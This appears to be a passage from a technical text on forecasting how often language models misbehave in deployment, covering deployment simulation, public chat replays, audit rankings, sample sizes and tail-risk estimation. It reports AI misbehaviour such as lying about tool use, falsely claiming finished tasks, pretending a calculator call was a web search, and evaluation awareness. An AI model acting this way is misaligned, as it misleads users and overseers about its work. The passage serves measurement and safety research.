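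Their rule makes the number of real answers proportional to the standard deviation that remains after correction. For cells with shares $\pi_c$ and remaining standard deviations $\sigma_c$, it becomes $n_c \propto \pi_c\sigma_c$. Suppose 30% of conversations concern health, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.4, and 70% concern coding, with 0.1. Of 100 real conversations, 63 should then be about health. The standard error would be 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 if the team sampled topics in proportion to real use. The team has to correct each topic separately and weight the results by 30% and 70%, because the 100 conversations are no longer a random sample of all use.

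## Estimating how often a model will misbehave

The team will learn how close its 3% estimate was only after release, however carefully it weights and corrects the figure. In June 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour for several of its own models. Its researchers made the predictions with a method they call deployment simulation, in which a new model answers old conversations. After release, they measured how often the model misbehaved with real users.

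### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* starts with a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. The unreleased model answers each one, with the earlier part of the conversation as context. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply, using a separate fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader scores a sample of the new model's real replies.

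The researchers drew every record in this test set at random from real ones, so they need neither a generator nor weights. Only the new model's surroundings are synthetic, such as the results its tools return. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the "real" rates are only rates of flagged replies. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, the predicted and "real" rates will both be too low, and the forecast will still look accurate.

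The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They filed forecasts on 6 March, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the study looked at the outcomes. The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

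The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, much like the team's 20 conversations. Challenging prompts exist for only nine categories, all disallowed content. For the other forecast, the researchers assumed that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the previous one.

### How the forecasts turned out

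The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
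| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The success rates of 92% and 54% given earlier come from only 13 cases, across three releases and the nine categories with challenging prompts. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Part of this gap comes from extremism, where no model failed on the challenging prompts. The prompts therefore couldn't show a direction of change in any of the three extremism cases, and the researchers counted all three as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times.

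The simulation's forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of flagged replies, a measure that gives common behaviours the most weight. The simulation scored better for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by a margin that chance could easily produce. It forecast that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average.

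The simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rates than the old rates were in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers care most about the large changes, but they don't know in advance which categories those will be. Forecasts of large changes were not reliable either. The simulation correctly forecast that lies about tools would triple. But for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, it forecast a fall from 11.0 to 1.7, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

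Errors of this size were unusual. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times as large. The forecasts for all three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to get when some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

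The method also has to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, so the researchers had an automated audit search the simulated replies for them. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that release. This is the only known test of the audit's sensitivity, because the researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

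### Where the errors came from

A simulated rate can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated surroundings differ from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate when model $X$ answers conversations from model $Y$'s users, and $r(X)$ the rate in real use. Then

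$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)} \times \frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)} .$$

The first factor on the right is the error from the choice of conversations, and the second is the error from the surroundings. These errors can partly cancel each other.

The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the surroundings account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that sampled their simulated replies and the software that serves users. They have since fixed this difference.

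Using old conversations may have caused little error because these releases were only months apart and people used them in similar ways. The researchers warn against expecting so little error when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Within one release, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than it changed between releases, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of that. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent traffic.

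The test with a model's own conversations is worth copying. If the company knows how often the old assistant fails in real use, the team can have its generator write ordinary cases in realistic proportions, run the old assistant on them, and compare the two failure rates. A large gap would reveal a fault in the evaluation before anyone relied on it for the new model.

An agent's surroundings are the hardest to simulate because it may read and change hundreds of files in one session. An unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. Access to all of these raised the realism win rate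 from 11.6% to 49.5%. GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates in these simulations were also close to its real rates.

The errors probably had little to do with the model recognising that it was being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in each group of conventional tests.

### An old public seed

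Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in place of ChatGPT's private traffic, which they can't replay. WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

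Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of roughly a factor of three for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports an average error of a factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The two accounts also differ on how much the error grows when graders can't see the model's private reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't see. For the misalignment categories, the average error rises from 3.6 to 4.0 in the first account and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the second. Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the additional models in their analysis.

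An average error of a factor of three is good for a seed two to three years old, but individual forecasts can be much worse. Covering 95% of forecasts takes a margin of a factor of 11 in either direction, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

Conversations with older models can reveal faults that first appear in a newer one. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a similar rate to real use, although neither of the models that wrote the original replies did this. Users' requests for sums haven't changed much since 2023, and the fault lies in how the new model handles them.

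WildChat gave far worse estimates for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. They report errors for these about 37 times those for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are the agentic ones, so it is better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size. The gap is easier to explain, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, 3% are a single greeting, and reweighting such conversations cannot produce long coding sessions.

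### Ranking models and measuring rates

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 of its prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, given no list of categories, judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in a published chart of scores from Petri, whose auditor model invents its conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

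This is surprising, because WildChat consists of ordinary and mostly short chats, while Petri tests for deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The same general tendency may govern how a model behaves in ordinary chats and when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case we could infer little about serious misbehaviour from the agreement.

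The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. Any set of conversations will give a model many chances to be careless and few to resist a shutdown, so the common faults can easily dominate an average. Newer models also do better on both measures, which alone would produce much of the agreement. A better test would compare the rankings on Petri's scores for individual behaviours, or among models released at about the same time.

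The data also warrants caution because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the names in Petri's chart from release dates, and because the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

Even if an audit ranks models correctly, its rates may be wrong. Suppose three models misbehave in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of real conversations, and an audit finds misbehaviour in 10%, 15% and 40% of its test conversations. The order is correct, but the rates are 75 to 100 times too high. An evaluator can therefore learn something from comparing models on Petri's scores or Bloom's elicitation rates without treating either as the rate of misbehaviour in real use.

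Rankings are much less reliable for single behaviours and similar models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each of 18 behaviours, once by WildChat and once by real use, and the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. In the companion paper, using WildChat to pick the better of two GPT-5-series models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These figures matter more for a release decision than the 0.97 does, because they compare a test with real use rather than with another test.

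The team could therefore use its 1,000 cases to compare two new candidates if the gap between them is large. A comparison with the old assistant would be unfair, because the team chose seed conversations in which that assistant had failed.

### How many conversations a rare behaviour takes

If a behaviour occurs at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ randomly chosen conversations is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if 100,000 conversations contain no case, the rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant with a million conversations a week would misbehave about 30 times a week.

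One case is not enough to estimate a rate. With $k$ cases, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so reducing it to 20% of the estimate takes about 25 cases.

| True rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of one case | Conversations for about 25 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 250 million |

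Comparing two models takes at least as many conversations. A developer needs about 2.3 million with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a behaviour has doubled from 1 to 2 per 100,000.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

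Looking for unknown behaviours takes more data than checking for a known one. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour occurring at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. When the audit found none, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. The same sample would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000 for one known behaviour with no cases.

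All of this assumes that the conversations are independent and come from real use. If the team's 1,000 cases are worth only 39 independent ones, finding no failures would only rule out failure rates above 7%, and only for conversations like those in the test set. Every outcome would also be the same, so the team would have to estimate the correlation between variants from an earlier model that did fail.

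An evaluator can save on conversations by sampling the risky ones more often and then correcting for it. If $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this method, importance sampling, to models that all answer more than 99.9% of a set of questions correctly. Their estimated failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which a small test would have missed.

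Nobody can write down $P$ for real conversations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define their own $P$ by turning random numbers into 40-token strings. They run 1,000 of these prompts, keep the tenth that produce the most extreme replies, explore variations of those, and repeat. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and replies of at least 20,000 tokens, they narrowed the prompts three times. About a third of the final prompts produced replies that long, so the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of ordinary random draws would have produced about one such reply.

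But the result depends on the invented $P$. When Eshra and colleagues used a different model's vocabulary to build the prompts, some estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore describe their figures as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of real prevalence.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test records only whether the model failed, not how likely it was to fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that likelihood to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test. They define a query's elicitation probability $p(x)$ as the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query the model has answered safely once might still have an elicitation probability of 1%.

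The forecast concerns the highest elicitation probability among $n$ future queries. It uses the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share $S(\psi)$ of queries above a high score follows

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b .$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$.

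Suppose the team has tested 1,000 queries, and on the fitted line one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. As the number of queries grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, $-\ln p$ halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If the line continues, one query in 10,000 will exceed 10% and one in 100,000 will exceed 32%. The team would forecast that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that makes the model misbehave about a third of the time, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

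Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% when they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead.

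In most of these experiments, $p(x)$ was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Calculating this takes little computation, but it misses every other way of giving the same instructions. The method also assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution, which is not true of the team's cases.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, removed the need for a fixed sentence. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sampled replies from the altered model, and weighted each one by its probability under the original. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, though the method requires access to the model's internals. Their results also show that testing each query once can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B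 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once, using the most likely word at every step. When it answered each query 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Rewording a query mattered just as much. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. A generator that writes all 50 variants in one tidy style could therefore miss the phrasing that causes the failure.

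Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst case among the rest, with good results. But the rewordings came from only 309 originals, so a random split puts versions of nearly every original in both the sample and the remainder. The test therefore shows that the forecast extends to new wordings, but it doesn't show whether the forecast extends to new kinds of request.

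Forecasts from small test sets fail on new kinds of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) tried the method on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word as the risk score. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

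Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to three sources. The first is chance, which affects every model in much the same way. The second is that the true relationship may curve away from the fitted line. The third is the sampling zero again, a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set but present in deployment. If a dangerous kind makes up 0.32% of queries, a test set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while 891 later queries have a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, which may reveal nothing about how the model will handle the rare kind.

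A good fit to the test data does not rule out such an error, and it can mislead even about the queries in the test. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how quickly very toxic replies become rarer as the toxicity score rises. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change this measure by 0.28, and the data passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009. Zhou calculated that detecting a real difference of 0.10 between two models takes at least 31,000 prompts for each. Zhou did not test the method of Jones and colleagues, but that method also relies on the shape of the tail, which it estimates from ten points.

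Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. On the toxic WildChat prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 while changing the model very little. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an experiment without safeguards, where the model had to keep a password secret, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from 11% to over 50%.
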